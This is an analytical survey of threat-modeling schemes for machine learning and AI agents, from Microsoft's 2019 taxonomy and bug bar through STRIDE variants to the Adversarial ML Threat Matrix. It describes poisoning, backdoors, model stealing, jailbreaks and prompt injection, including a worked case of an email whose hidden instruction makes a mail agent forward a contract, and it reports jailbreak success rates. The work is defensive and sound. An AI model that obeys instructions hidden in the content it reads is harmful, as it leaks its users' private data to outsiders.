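For each threat, Marshall and colleagues name a "traditional parallel", an attack on ordinary software that security staff already know how to handle. They also give nearly every threat a severity. Siva Kumar and colleagues had watched developers and lawyers translate machine learning attacks into familiar ones in the same way, and had wanted to correct them. Siva Kumar worked on both documents, and drawing parallels is compatible with correcting that habit as long as the parallels are good.

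| No. | Threat | Traditional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Targeted misclassification | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| 1b | Source/target misclassification | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| 1c | Random misclassification | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
| 1d | Confidence reduction | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
| 2a | Targeted data poisoning | Trojaned host from which the attacker persists on the network | Critical |
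| 2b | Indiscriminate data poisoning | Authenticated denial of service against a high-value asset | Important |
| 3 | Model inversion | Targeted, covert information disclosure | Important; Critical if sensitive or personal data leaks |
| 4 | Membership inference | Data privacy | None: "a privacy issue, not a security issue" |
| 5 | Model stealing | Unauthenticated, read-only tampering, or information disclosure (with a question mark) | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise Moderate |
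| 6 | Neural net reprogramming | None: an abuse scenario | Important to Critical |
| 7 | Adversarial example in the physical domain | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |
| 8 | Malicious provider recovering training data | Targeted information disclosure | Important for personal data, otherwise Moderate |
| 9 | Attack on the supply chain | Compromised third-party dependency; app store unknowingly hosting malware | Critical |
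| 10 | Backdoor | Compromised security dependency, update mechanism or certificate authority | Critical |
| 11 | Exploiting software dependencies | Compromised open-source dependency; web server flaw | Variable, up to Critical |

The parallels work best near the bottom of the table. A tampered model in a public collection is much like malware in an app store, and a familiar defence applies. The provider publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and people check it before using the download. The taxonomy mentions a study of models for Caffe, a machine learning toolkit, in which 22 models had no hash and one did not match its hash. A hash does not protect against a backdoor that the provider planted, because the file still matches the hash. For that case, Marshall and colleagues advise companies to train sensitive models themselves.

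Comparing targeted poisoning to a trojaned host, a machine on which an intruder has hidden a malicious program, also helps up to a point. It prompts an incident responder to ask when the contamination began, isolate what it touched and go back to a clean version. But a model is harder to clean than a machine, which an administrator can wipe before reinstalling its software from a trusted copy. A poisoned model contains no separate malicious part to delete, so the team has to find the bad examples among perhaps millions of good ones and train again. If the bad examples entered the data before the oldest saved model was trained, going back to that model won't remove their effect.

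Random misclassification and confidence reduction resemble denial of service because they make the system less useful while they last. One form of confidence reduction floods administrators with false alarms. The suggested response, limiting the number of alerts from a single source, comes directly from experience with ordinary flooding attacks. Users normally notice when a service goes down, but a classifier under attack keeps giving answers, some of them wrong, and the usual monitoring for crashes and delays will show nothing unusual.

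The parallel for targeted misclassification is much weaker. In their entry on perturbation, Marshall and colleagues note that the result "isn't necessarily an access violation or EOP" (elevation of privilege). They then liken targeted misclassification to remote elevation of privilege because, they argue, the attacker now controls the model. But he has less control than an intruder with administrator rights has over a server, since he gets the classification he wanted only on his own input and the model treats everyone else's input as before. The usual remedies, removing excess rights and patching the flaw that granted them, are therefore of little use.

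The parallel does convey urgency. If someone shines a coloured light on a stop sign and a self-driving car runs through it, the result may be as bad as anything an intruder could do with administrator rights. But Marshall and colleagues assign the Critical rating by type of misclassification, whatever the model is for. One of their examples of source/target misclassification is harmless email marked as spam, so misfiling a newsletter could get the same rating as causing a car to run a stop sign. For inversion and stealing, they let the rating depend on the data or the model at stake, and it would make sense to do the same for evasion.

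Microsoft's question mark suggests that model stealing was the hardest threat to classify. "Read-only tampering" is close to a contradiction, since tampering means changing something, and "unauthenticated" does not describe a paying customer with a valid key. Information disclosure is a better match. It suggests returning less information as a defense, and two of the listed mitigations do this by rounding the confidence scores and hiding unnecessary detail.

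Marshall and colleagues' treatment of membership inference is hard to defend on its merits. They call it a privacy issue because the attacker learns that a record was in the training set but does not obtain the data itself, and they would leave the response to Microsoft's privacy staff. But if a hospital trained the model on patients with a particular disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals the diagnosis. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify the same attack as a breach of confidentiality, which in STRIDE would be information disclosure. Separating privacy from security may still make sense for allocating work inside a large company, but a smaller firm with no privacy team could easily conclude that nobody has to deal with the problem.

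Dropping the parallel leads to sensible advice on reprogramming. Marshall and colleagues say that a company is more likely to disable the offender's account than to open a security incident. Disabling the account works if the company can identify the offender and he cannot open another one. Their example is a little confusing because it involves weak access controls on a face-recognition interface, while the taxonomy describes reprogramming as an attack that breaks no access rule.

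Many of these difficulties stem from how the security properties behind STRIDE's categories are defined. *STRIDE-AI*, a later method that redefines those properties for machine learning, criticises Microsoft's approach for not addressing their definition. This is slightly unfair, because Siva Kumar and colleagues do define confidentiality, integrity and availability. But they define integrity as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. A spammer who rewords his message does not modify the filter, so its integrity is intact by that definition, even though the taxonomy lists perturbation as an attack on integrity.

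### Sorting reports with the bug bar

When an outside researcher or a customer reports a problem in a shipped product, the responder uses the bug bar to decide how serious it is. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote this bug bar as a supplement to the SDL's existing one, which rates ordinary flaws. The responder finds the entry that matches the report, which gives a rating such as Critical or Important, and then follows the same procedure as for any other flaw with that rating. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, the Microsoft Security Response Center and all the company's product teams use this standard process.

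A team that runs a spam filter might receive two reports. In the first, a researcher shows that a customer can copy the scoring model through its interface. The guide rates model stealing as Important here because the filter is a security product, and the team can respond by rounding the scores. In the second, a user forwards a fraudulent message that got through. Read literally, the guide rates this as Critical because an attacker wanted the misclassification, but a team that treated every missed message as Critical would have no time for other work. Marshall and colleagues describe an attacker who can "induce specific bypasses at will", which suggests that they had a repeatable method in mind. A responder would need to know that to apply the rating sensibly.

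The bug bar has nine entries instead of eleven. It merges the two threats from malicious providers and omits flaws in software dependencies, presumably because the ordinary bug bar covers them. It includes reprogramming, again described as a matter of taking down accounts. It also includes membership inference, even though this is not a security issue according to the guide.

The version on Microsoft's website now describes each threat without rating it, and refers readers to a newer classification from the Microsoft Security Response Center for ratings. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced this classification as an update to the company's existing bug bar, so the AI categories are again an addition to the older scheme.

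### Shostack's review and the Berryville Institute

Shostack was glad that Microsoft was still investing in threat modeling, and sympathised with anyone trying to list what could go wrong with machine learning. But he was puzzled by the advice to change how one views trust boundaries. He took this to mean considering where the training data comes from and recognising the trust boundaries there, which seemed to him part of tracking every boundary rather than a new way of viewing them. That is probably true for an analyst as thorough as Shostack. The instruction to assume that the data is already compromised goes further, because it requires a plan to detect and undo the damage even if every boundary appears to be in order.

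His more practical objection was that the many review questions implied a security adviser leading the exercise shortly before launch, when changes are expensive. He suggested asking them in the future tense, so that "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" becomes "Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?" A team that hears the question early enough can still decide not to train on those inputs.

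Shostack was also surprised to find so little about bias, such as face recognition that works less well for some racial groups. Three of the eight questions on harm to customers concerned trolling or bad publicity, which he attributed to Tay. The closest entry among the unintentional failures was distributional shift, but he thought it was a poor prompt for considering bias, because a model can learn a bias from training data that represents the world accurately. He did not settle whether to treat the new attacks as subsets of STRIDE, an approach he was exploring in his own courses, or to create a new model of attacks, as Microsoft had done.

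The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which studies machine learning security, responded on its blog. On January 16 Shostack added a link to the response, which he credited to "Victor", probably Victor Shepardson, who works on the institute's research. Shostack called the analysis interesting and said it reminded him that published threat models should have names and version numbers, so that people can discuss them precisely. For example, the printable version of Microsoft's taxonomy explains the verdict on access for each attack, while the web version gives only a yes or a no and so omits that the "yes" for malicious providers depends on the contract.

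The institute was also working on a different approach, published that same January as *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) start from the design of a generic machine learning system and look for risks in each part. According to Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, most earlier work had focused on protecting running systems against particular attacks. That description fits the second half of Microsoft's guide better than the first, which was also meant for design reviews.

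### What Microsoft changed in 2026

In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that it was expanding the SDL to cover AI-specific concerns. That month it also published new advice on threat modeling in *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*. Most of the advice concerns generative systems, which produce text or images, and agents that act through tools.

Much of the older guidance still applies. Teams should still map where untrusted data enters and ask who the adversary is and what he wants, and model theft, poisoning and inversion are still among the threats. The main change is in the most important boundary. In 2019 Microsoft worried mainly about training data. It now gives similar weight to the text a trained model reads in use, because a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream and may treat either as a command. The system assembles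 this text from the user's request, stored memory and retrieved documents. Microsoft calls this assembly process "a first-class security boundary" and wants teams to treat any point where outside data can influence it as high-risk by default.

The 2019 guide was organised around a list of attacks, while the 2026 advice begins with assets, including some that STRIDE's data-flow diagrams do not show, such as users' safety and their trust in the system's answers. The advice now also covers accidents, such as people relying on wrong answers or using a system for something it was not designed to do, and names the reinforcement of bias as a risk. Microsoft describes threat modeling as a continuing task for engineers, product staff and designers, which is close to what Shostack had asked for.

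Microsoft also rejects the common practice of ranking risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. If a system handles two billion requests a day, a failure that occurs once in a million requests will occur 2,000 times a day. Microsoft therefore recommends ranking risks by severity and using likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. The argument is sound for a service of that size, but a company whose internal assistant handles a thousand requests a day would see the same failure about once every three years, so it has less reason to ignore likelihood when ranking risks.

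The largest change is in the mitigations. In 2019 Marshall and colleagues said they were describing steps already in use at Microsoft, but many of their entries summarise academic papers on making a model harder to fool. One such method, feature squeezing, compares the model's output on an input with its output on a simplified copy and treats a large difference as a sign of attack. Another certifies, for a given input, that no attack can push the model's error above a certain value. They named differential privacy for membership inference and homomorphic encryption for malicious providers, but recommended research into both because Microsoft had little experience with them.

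None of these techniques appears among the measures that Microsoft recommends in 2026. Microsoft now assumes that the model will sometimes misunderstand what it reads, and recommends measures that limit the resulting harm. It advises developers to separate the system's instructions from untrusted content, give an agent only the access it needs, check outputs before data leaves the system, and require a person's approval for risky or irreversible actions. An email agent that is tricked by an instruction hidden in a message would still need someone's consent to forward private documents. The SDL has long allowed teams to accept some risks, so Microsoft exaggerates the contrast with traditional threat modeling when it says that the older approach assumes teams can mitigate risks completely.

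Microsoft does not explicitly withdraw any of the 2019 mitigations or cite research that defeated them, so their absence suggests that its priorities changed rather than that the mitigations failed. Some of them do not suit the newer systems. Marshall and colleagues advised teams to define a well-formed input and reject everything else, which is feasible for a model that reads X-rays but not for one that accepts any sentence. A minimum delay between queries slows down an attacker who needs many attempts, but does little against a hidden instruction that works the first time. Microsoft still lists request limits and revoking access, but now as responses to abuse that a team has already detected.

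## STRIDE redefined for models, data and AI agents

Microsoft's 2019 guidance kept the six STRIDE categories unchanged and listed machine learning attacks alongside them. Academic researchers have since tried to change the categories. Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani redefined all six for machine learning in *STRIDE-AI* (2021) and extended the method in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). Two of the more recent proposals, which deal with chatbots and AI agents, broaden the six categories to cover attacks such as prompt injection, and another adds a seventh category.

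Mauri and Damiani wrote for security analysts who must assess a machine learning system without being experts in machine learning. They thought the many papers on individual attacks had left these analysts unsure what to do, so their procedure starts from what the system contains rather than from a list of attacks.

### From assets to failures to threats

The analyst begins with the model's life cycle. Developers settle the requirements, collect and clean data, train the model, tune its settings, deploy it and retrain it when conditions change. At each stage they produce or use assets, which Mauri and Damiani sort into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts.

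Next the team works out how each asset could fail. In the 2022 version it does so through failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a routine that began in the military and spread to aerospace and other industries. A failure mode is a way in which something can fail, and an effect is the harm that results. The work has four steps:

1. The people responsible for each type of asset list its functions.
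2. The managers of the exercise note what each function depends on, including functions of other assets.
3. They identify defects that could impair a function, with the causes and effects of each.
4. Security analysts match the failures to the security properties they violate, and each property points to a STRIDE threat.

Mauri and Damiani suggest questions such as what the asset must not do, what has gone wrong with it in the past and how someone could misuse it. The table gives their results for data assets, with threats abbreviated to their STRIDE letters.

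| Data asset | How it can fail | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | They ignore regulations or the severity of information leaks | D |
| Raw data | It does not represent the domain well | S, I, D, E |
| Labelled data | Someone changes labels, deletes items or adds spurious ones | S, T |
| Validation data, used to check a model during training | A single altered item may end the training too early | T, D |
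| Augmented data, made by transforming or generating examples | It is inconsistent with the original training set | T, D |
| Held-out test cases, used to check a model in service | Accuracy on them does not reflect the business goals | T, I, D |
| Inferences, meaning the model's outputs | They carry little useful information | S, T, D, E |

This approach would help the mail filter's team find the spammer who files false reports from a real account, whom the team would probably miss with ordinary STRIDE. With FMEA, the team asks how wrong labels could get into the training store. User reports are an obvious route, whether or not the user is entitled to file them. The team would also find accidental causes, such as staff who report newsletters as spam because they are tired of them.

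Matching failures to threats takes judgment, even with the table. Mauri and Damiani list perturbation attacks (evasion) under raw data, but the table's row for raw data has no T for tampering. In their case study, they add the T and drop the I (information disclosure) and the D (denial of service). The method allows this because the expert chooses which properties matter for each asset, so two experts could identify different threats for the same asset.

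### What the six letters mean for a model

Mauri and Damiani redefine the security properties behind STRIDE as follows.

| Threat | Property violated | Definition for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | One can verify that the model generated the output attributed to it |
| Tampering | Integrity | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to information used or generated during the model's life cycle |
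| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model generated its output |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Using the model exposes nothing except its input and output |
| Denial of service | Availability | The model computes useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the corresponding outputs |

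Confidentiality can be defined more exactly for training data. Let *F* be the model trained on a training set *f*, and let *F′* be the model trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, which is the same set with one entry *e* replaced by a random entry *r*. The training set is confidential if someone can infer the same information about *e* from observing *F* as from observing *F′*. Some models fail this test by design. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new item the label of the most similar training example, so the training set is part of the model.

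Under this definition, membership inference is information disclosure. If an observer can tell from a hospital's model that a certain patient was in the study, the patient's record has affected what the model reveals. This improves on Microsoft's guide, which left the attack to privacy staff. But the definition is very strict because it allows no leakage. Differential privacy, which it resembles, has a parameter for how much leakage is acceptable, and few useful models would pass a test that allows none. Mauri and Damiani apply the same definition to validation and augmented data, but it does not cover the model itself. A customer can copy a model's behavior through its interface without learning anything about a particular record.

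Two of the gaps in Microsoft's guidance remain. Integrity still depends on who has authorisation, so the spammer with a real account may not violate it, even though FMEA has helped the team find him. Reworded spam is also still hard to assign to a category. In 2022 Mauri and Damiani explained that availability requires the model's learned boundary between classes to be "essentially correct". A filter that misses one reworded message could easily meet that standard.

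### A solar company's training data

Mauri and Damiani tried their method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. The system belongs to a European renewable energy company they call LIGHT. Sensors at each station send readings to a data logger, which signs them and forwards them to LIGHT. The company processes the readings and passes them to TOREADOR, a platform from an EU research project, which uses them to train a model and predict failures. LIGHT's staff use the predictions to decide what to repair.

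The case study lists nine assets and examines one, the stream of training data from LIGHT to TOREADOR. Because this data is labelled, it needs authenticity and integrity, which spoofing and tampering threaten. Spoofing would mean posing as LIGHT to the platform or as the model to LIGHT. To tamper with the data, an attacker could either add readings that did not come from LIGHT or flip the labels on genuine readings, perhaps so that signs of a failing component count as normal.

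The loggers' signatures rule out added readings, so the analyst can delete that branch of the threat tree. The signatures don't prevent flipped labels, because LIGHT adds the labels after the logger has signed the reading. An analyst who only checked whether the data was signed could easily miss this.

Mauri and Damiani ranked the two threats with DREAD, though they acknowledged that its scores are subjective. They averaged the five factors instead of adding them.

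| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |

Both are "medium risk". The ranking is fragile, since an analyst who gave tampering two points less for damage would have produced a tie.

Mauri and Damiani did not choose a control against flipped labels in the case study, since selecting controls was outside the scope of their paper. They regretted that no framework of controls for machine learning existed. They suggested that distributed ledgers, which are shared records that are hard to alter afterwards, could provide one, but did not apply the idea to LIGHT. More simply, LIGHT could sign each label together with its reading. That would expose changes made on the way to TOREADOR, but not a false label assigned by someone inside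 LIGHT.

In the 2022 version, Mauri and Damiani also analysed the trained model. Someone with remote access to the platform could move the model from a GPU to a CPU, doubling its response time. The predictions would be just as accurate but out of date by the time they arrived.

The case study is evidence that the method works on a real design and can produce a finding engineers could act on, but it doesn't show that the method beats ordinary STRIDE, which also covers tampering with data flows. Mauri and Damiani applied the method themselves, did not count the threats it missed and did not report attacking the system to confirm the ones it found.

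### The same six letters with wider meanings

A second paper called *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) does not cite Mauri and Damiani. Its separate method focuses on language models, keeping the six letters and pairing each with a kind of AI attack. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to systems built on large language models, also keeps the letters but rewords their definitions.

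| Category | *STRIDE-AI* (2026) | Moia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation, such as a fake service that records users' prompts | Impersonating a user, developer or administrator |
| Tampering | Poisoning of data or models | Manipulating data, the model's inputs or outputs, or its environment |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance, so that nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause | Attacking undetected because logging or authentication is inadequate |
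| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Obtaining sensitive information through prompts or reverse engineering |
| Denial of service | Inputs that maximise energy use and delay | Exhausting resources or wasting paid access |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass, including jailbreaks | Gaining unauthorised control of the model or of system resources |

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. This is arguably elevation of privilege, because the user gets the model to do something he isn't allowed to make it do. But a user who gets a chatbot to write forbidden text gains no access to files, accounts or machines, so there are no excess rights to remove.

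Moia and colleagues treat jailbreaks as violations of integrity, which fall under tampering in STRIDE. They concede that a jailbreak may leave the model's file unchanged, but argue that it breaks the safeguards that keep the model's behaviour predictable. Both readings are defensible, so a team that widens the STRIDE categories can put jailbreaks, the best-known attack on chatbots, in either of two categories.

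Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their approach on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. They wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each three times. Two reviewers judged whether the chatbot had left its intended role, revealed its instructions or produced prohibited content. The researchers then stripped markup from retrieved documents and enclosed emails in tags to set them apart from the system's instructions.

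| Type of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Payload splitting, which spreads an instruction over several fragments | 90% | 20% |
| Context manipulation | 80% | 15% |
| Role-play | 85% | 20% |
| Indirect injection through documents | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

Some of these figures must be rounded, because 75%, 85% and 15% of 30 attempts are not whole numbers. More importantly, the experiment tested the two changes, not the six STRIDE categories. Anyone who had heard of prompt injection could have tried the same defences without STRIDE. The researchers also say their threat model correctly predicted that indirect injection would be a critical risk, but the attack was already well known and they had included it among their prompts.

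They score risks by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5, and call a score of 20 or more critical. The injection risk fell from 20 (4 × 5) to 10 (2 × 5), which is medium. They acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on the analyst and that the results are limited because they come from a single sandbox test.

Moia and colleagues worked from the literature instead. They narrowed 2,217 search results to 156 papers, added 42 more that those papers cited, and listed 52 threats. They then scored each threat with both version 3.1 of CVSS, a standard 10-point scale for the severity of software flaws, and a risk rating from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The two results often differed. Stealing a system's hidden prompt scored a low 3.1 on CVSS but high on OWASP's rating. Six threats were critical under OWASP's method and none under CVSS.

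Moia and colleagues next applied STRIDE to four imagined systems and adjusted the CVSS scores for each. This is useful because the same attack can be easier in one design than in another. Impersonating a user scores 6.4 for a cloud application but 5.0 for a chatbot on someone's own device, where the attacker needs physical access or malware. They say that changed conditions raised the score for wasting a victim's paid access, but the score falls from 6.9 in the general list to 4.8 in the scenario. They describe the scores as their own interpretations, and they did not test the attacks or measure how well combinations of defences work.

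The analysis of an AI agent illustrates the problem with broad categories. Of the eleven risks it lists, nine count as tampering and seven fall under at least three STRIDE categories. If manipulating a model's inputs is tampering, so is nearly every attack on a system that accepts text. An analyst who learns that a risk involves tampering, information disclosure and denial of service still has to do most of the work of choosing a defence.

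### A seventh letter for AI agents

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds an "A" for attacks specific to AI agents. The new category covers four main threats: prompt injection; *context poisoning*, which corrupts the agent's memory or the information it is currently using; *reasoning subversion*, which interferes with how the agent reaches a decision; and *unsafe tool invocation*, which gets the agent to use a tool in a harmful way.

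ASTRIDE is also a program that automates the analysis. Three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, each examine a diagram of the system and list threats. Another language model combines the lists into a single threat model with suggested defences. Bandara and colleagues trained the vision models on two thirds of a set of about 1,200 artificially generated diagrams with threats marked on them, and kept a sixth for validation and a sixth for testing.

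The published evaluation consists mainly of training curves and examples. In one example, a model found only prompt injection before training, but afterwards it also found context poisoning in the agent's reasoning component and unsafe use of tools. Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification, but they report no accuracy figure, even for the diagrams they had set aside for testing, and no comparison with human analysts. They report signs of overfitting, meaning the models may have learned peculiarities of the training diagrams. The evaluation also doesn't show whether adding the "A" helps, because they did not compare versions with and without it.

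The letter is a useful reminder, because an analyst whose list includes "prompt injection" will think of it, while one who sees only "elevation of privilege" may not. It also saves the team from arguing about whether a hidden instruction in an email counts as tampering.

But ASTRIDE's new category, "A", groups threats by the kind of system under attack, while the six original letters group them by the property they violate. Grouping by target can work well if a scheme does it throughout, as MAESTRO, a framework for AI agents, does with system layers. In ASTRIDE the two groupings overlap. For example, an injected instruction that makes an agent leak a document is both an attack on an agent and a breach of confidentiality. One team might record it under "A", another under "I" and a third under both, so their threat counts would not be comparable.

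Unlike tampering, which points to integrity checks, "A" also does not point to a type of defence. In the example above, the trained model recommended cleaning inputs, validating the agent's context and restricting access to tools. The last two are ordinary defences against tampering and elevation of privilege, and they follow from the particular threats inside the category rather than from the category itself. As companies turn more of their software into agents, most of the threats a team finds could also fall under "A", and the category would then do little to sort them.

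### One malicious email under each scheme

Suppose an agent sorts an employee's mail and can open her documents and send messages. An outsider emails her a question about an invoice and hides in the email an instruction for the agent to forward him her latest contract. The agent reads the email and sends him the contract.

| Scheme | Where the attack goes | Defences that go with it |
|---|---|---|
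| Original STRIDE | Information disclosure and elevation of privilege | Limit the agent's access and control what leaves the company |
| Mauri and Damiani | Probably elevation of privilege, through the authorisation property | None given |
| *STRIDE-AI* (2026) | Elevation of privilege, as alignment bypass | Strip markup from emails and set them apart from instructions |
| Moia and colleagues | Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, plus elevation of privilege if the agent runs the attacker's code | Check inputs; if code can run, also isolate the agent and minimise its permissions |
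| Bandara and colleagues | Agent-specific attack, as prompt injection | Clean inputs and restrict access to tools |

Mauri and Damiani's definitions suit this case badly because they were written for prediction models. Their authorisation rule is that only authorised parties can submit inputs. An outsider who sends an email submits an input to the agent, so every ordinary message from a stranger would also break the rule.

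The label "alignment bypass" is also slightly inaccurate. Forwarding a contract is a normal task for this agent, and its safety training need not forbid it. The agent's mistake was to follow instructions from the wrong person. The matching defence is still reasonable, because separating the email from the system's instructions addresses that mistake. However, when the separation fails, as it did in about a tenth of the indirect attacks in the 2026 experiment, the agent can still send any document anywhere.

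Moia and colleagues have no entry for this exact attack. They score a malicious email that leads an agent to run code at 7.1, and a malicious web page that changes an application's behaviour at 5.9. They list minimum permissions as a defence against the email but not against the web page. A team that classed the theft of the contract with the web page attack, because no code runs, would therefore miss the advice to minimise permissions, which it needs most.

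Original STRIDE handles this attack better than its critics suggest, provided that someone has already thought of it. The outsider uses the employee's access to her documents, which is elevation of privilege in the ordinary sense, and a confidential contract leaves the company, which is information disclosure. Both categories lead to sensible defences, such as asking the employee to approve messages to new recipients. But the six categories don't prompt the team to consider that software can follow instructions in an email.

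Much of the disagreement between the schemes comes from using one set of categories both to remind people of attacks and to choose defences. ASTRIDE's extra letter is good for reminding people, while the original letters are better for choosing defences but become less useful for that as their meanings widen. A team could use the "A" as a prompt while it looks for threats, then break each attack into steps before assigning the other letters. In this example, the hidden line enters with the email, the agent acts with rights that the sender lacks, and the contract goes out. Two analysts might still disagree about whether the hidden line counts as tampering, but both would restrict what the agent can do and check where its messages go.

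## The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix of 2020

STRIDE and its variants are mainly for people who design systems. In October 2020, Microsoft, MITRE and eleven partners published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a taxonomy for people who defend systems that are already running. The matrix has the same layout as ATT&CK, with seven tactics. The release also included seven case studies and MITRE's *Adversarial Machine Learning 101*, a short introduction for security analysts.

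### What Microsoft heard from 28 organisations

Part of the case for the matrix came from a survey by Microsoft staff, several of whom later worked on the matrix. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), they interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to the developer who led model building and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, sometimes the same person. All the organisations had fairly mature machine learning projects. Sixteen built their models with toolkits such as TensorFlow, ten used cloud machine learning services, and two built everything themselves.

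The best-known result is that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems and wanted guidance. The detailed findings give 22 of 25, because three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily. The figure of 25 of 28 seems to count those three as lacking the tools. This makes little difference, since at least 22 of the 28 lacked them either way. MITRE later said that 25 organisations did not know how to secure their systems. That is a stronger claim but probably not far wrong, because only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning.

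All 28 said that the security of AI mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst was more worried about targeted phishing and malware than about attacks on machine learning, which the analyst thought looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that the big toolkits had already been tested against such attacks. A customer of a cloud service expected the provider to deal with the problem.

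The interviewers also went through the eleven attacks in Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six model stealing, four model inversion, four backdoors, three membership inference and two evasion. (These add up to 29, so there is a small error somewhere.) Nobody chose the other five, which include attacks on the supply chain. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning came first because people remembered the chatbot Tay.

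The survey's sample was small and not typical of industry. It included no startups, most of the organisations were based in the United States or Europe, and most worked in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and banking. Such organisations should be better prepared than average, so the survey may well understate the problem. The survey is also more than six years old. However, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), which modelled its industry interviews on the survey, cites a separate study, with 72 participants, that also found low awareness.

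As a partial remedy, Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed that researchers who publish a new attack on machine learning also register it in MITRE's ATT&CK framework. Analysts could then find it in the same place as ordinary attacks, for which ATT&CK provides a description, the groups known to use them and ideas for detecting them. The matrix followed eight months later and was a step in that direction, but MITRE noted that it was not yet part of ATT&CK.

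### A familiar layout for security analysts

MITRE lists the eleven partners as Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Deep Instinct, Two Six Labs, the University of Toronto, Cardiff University, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. Blake Strom, who had worked on ATT&CK at MITRE, was one of Microsoft's contributors.

Microsoft saw protecting machine learning as a job for security staff. Many analysts already used ATT&CK, so a matrix in the same style would spare them from learning a new framework. This was a sensible way to reach people who thought the threat was futuristic and had set aside no time for it.

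Mikel Rodriguez, who directed machine learning research at MITRE, gave another reason, arguing that people who try to imagine every possible vulnerability never make progress and that defenders should work from real incidents. This was a little unfair to design-time methods, since STRIDE's categories exist to limit that imagining. But an analyst monitoring a running system can't consider everything, and past attacks are a reasonable place to start.

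The matrix's creators also wanted to bring machine learning and software security together. Pin-Yu Chen, an IBM researcher who contributed to the matrix, told TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) that looking only at machine learning, or only at ordinary software, gives an incomplete analysis. He gave the example of a lender that replaces transparent rules for recommending loans with a neural network. The system does the same job, but the ways to attack and secure it may change considerably.

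Microsoft quoted a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks on AI through 2022 would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial samples. The material released with the matrix gave the figure as 30% of all cyberattacks, a far larger number. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief futurist, however, thought people often overstated the risks of AI, and recalled a power-industry saying that squirrels are the electric grid's most dangerous adversaries.

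### The seven tactics

The table lists the main techniques as the matrix's written descriptions arrange them, with some names shortened.

| Tactic | Specific to machine learning | Marked as coming from ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Acquire public information; discover the model; gather datasets; exploit the physical environment; replicate the model; steal the model | None |
| Initial access | Pre-trained model with a backdoor | Exploit a public-facing application; valid accounts; phishing; external remote services; trusted relationship |
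| Execution | Execute unsafe models | Execution via API; traditional software attacks |
| Persistence | Execute unsafe models | Account manipulation; implanted container image |
| Evasion | Evasion attack; model poisoning; data poisoning | None |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltrate training data; steal the model | Insecure storage |
| Impact | Defacement; denial of service | Stolen intellectual property; data encrypted for impact; system shutdown or reboot |

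During *reconnaissance*, an attacker learns about the model, for example by reading the company's papers, blog posts and press releases, or by collecting data similar to the model's training data. An attacker who can query the model can also train a copy, or "shadow model", on its answers. The matrix calls this replication if the copy has lower fidelity than the original, and stealing or extraction if the fidelity is equal.

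The main machine learning technique for *initial access* is to get the victim to adopt a ready-made model that contains a backdoor. For *execution* and *persistence*, the attacker uses a model file that does harm when it runs. Developers sometimes share models as pickles, a Python format for storing objects, and an attacker can embed code in the file to take control of the victim's machine. The execution column also covers ordinary flaws in machine learning software. Researchers had found known vulnerabilities in popular packages, including TensorFlow, so the analysts in the survey had trusted such packages too much.

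*Evasion* can take place online, against the live model, or offline, against a copy. Offline, the attacker can try many inputs without alerting the victim, then send one that works. The descriptions mention four ways to make such an input: a simple transformation such as cropping a picture, random noise, small calculated changes (an *adversarial example*), and a "happy string", which is harmless content attached to something malicious. For example, a spammer could paste ordinary business correspondence below an advertisement.

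Poisoning is in the same column. An attacker can change labels, add examples to a public dataset, or add "chaff", meaning junk data that makes the model less accurate.

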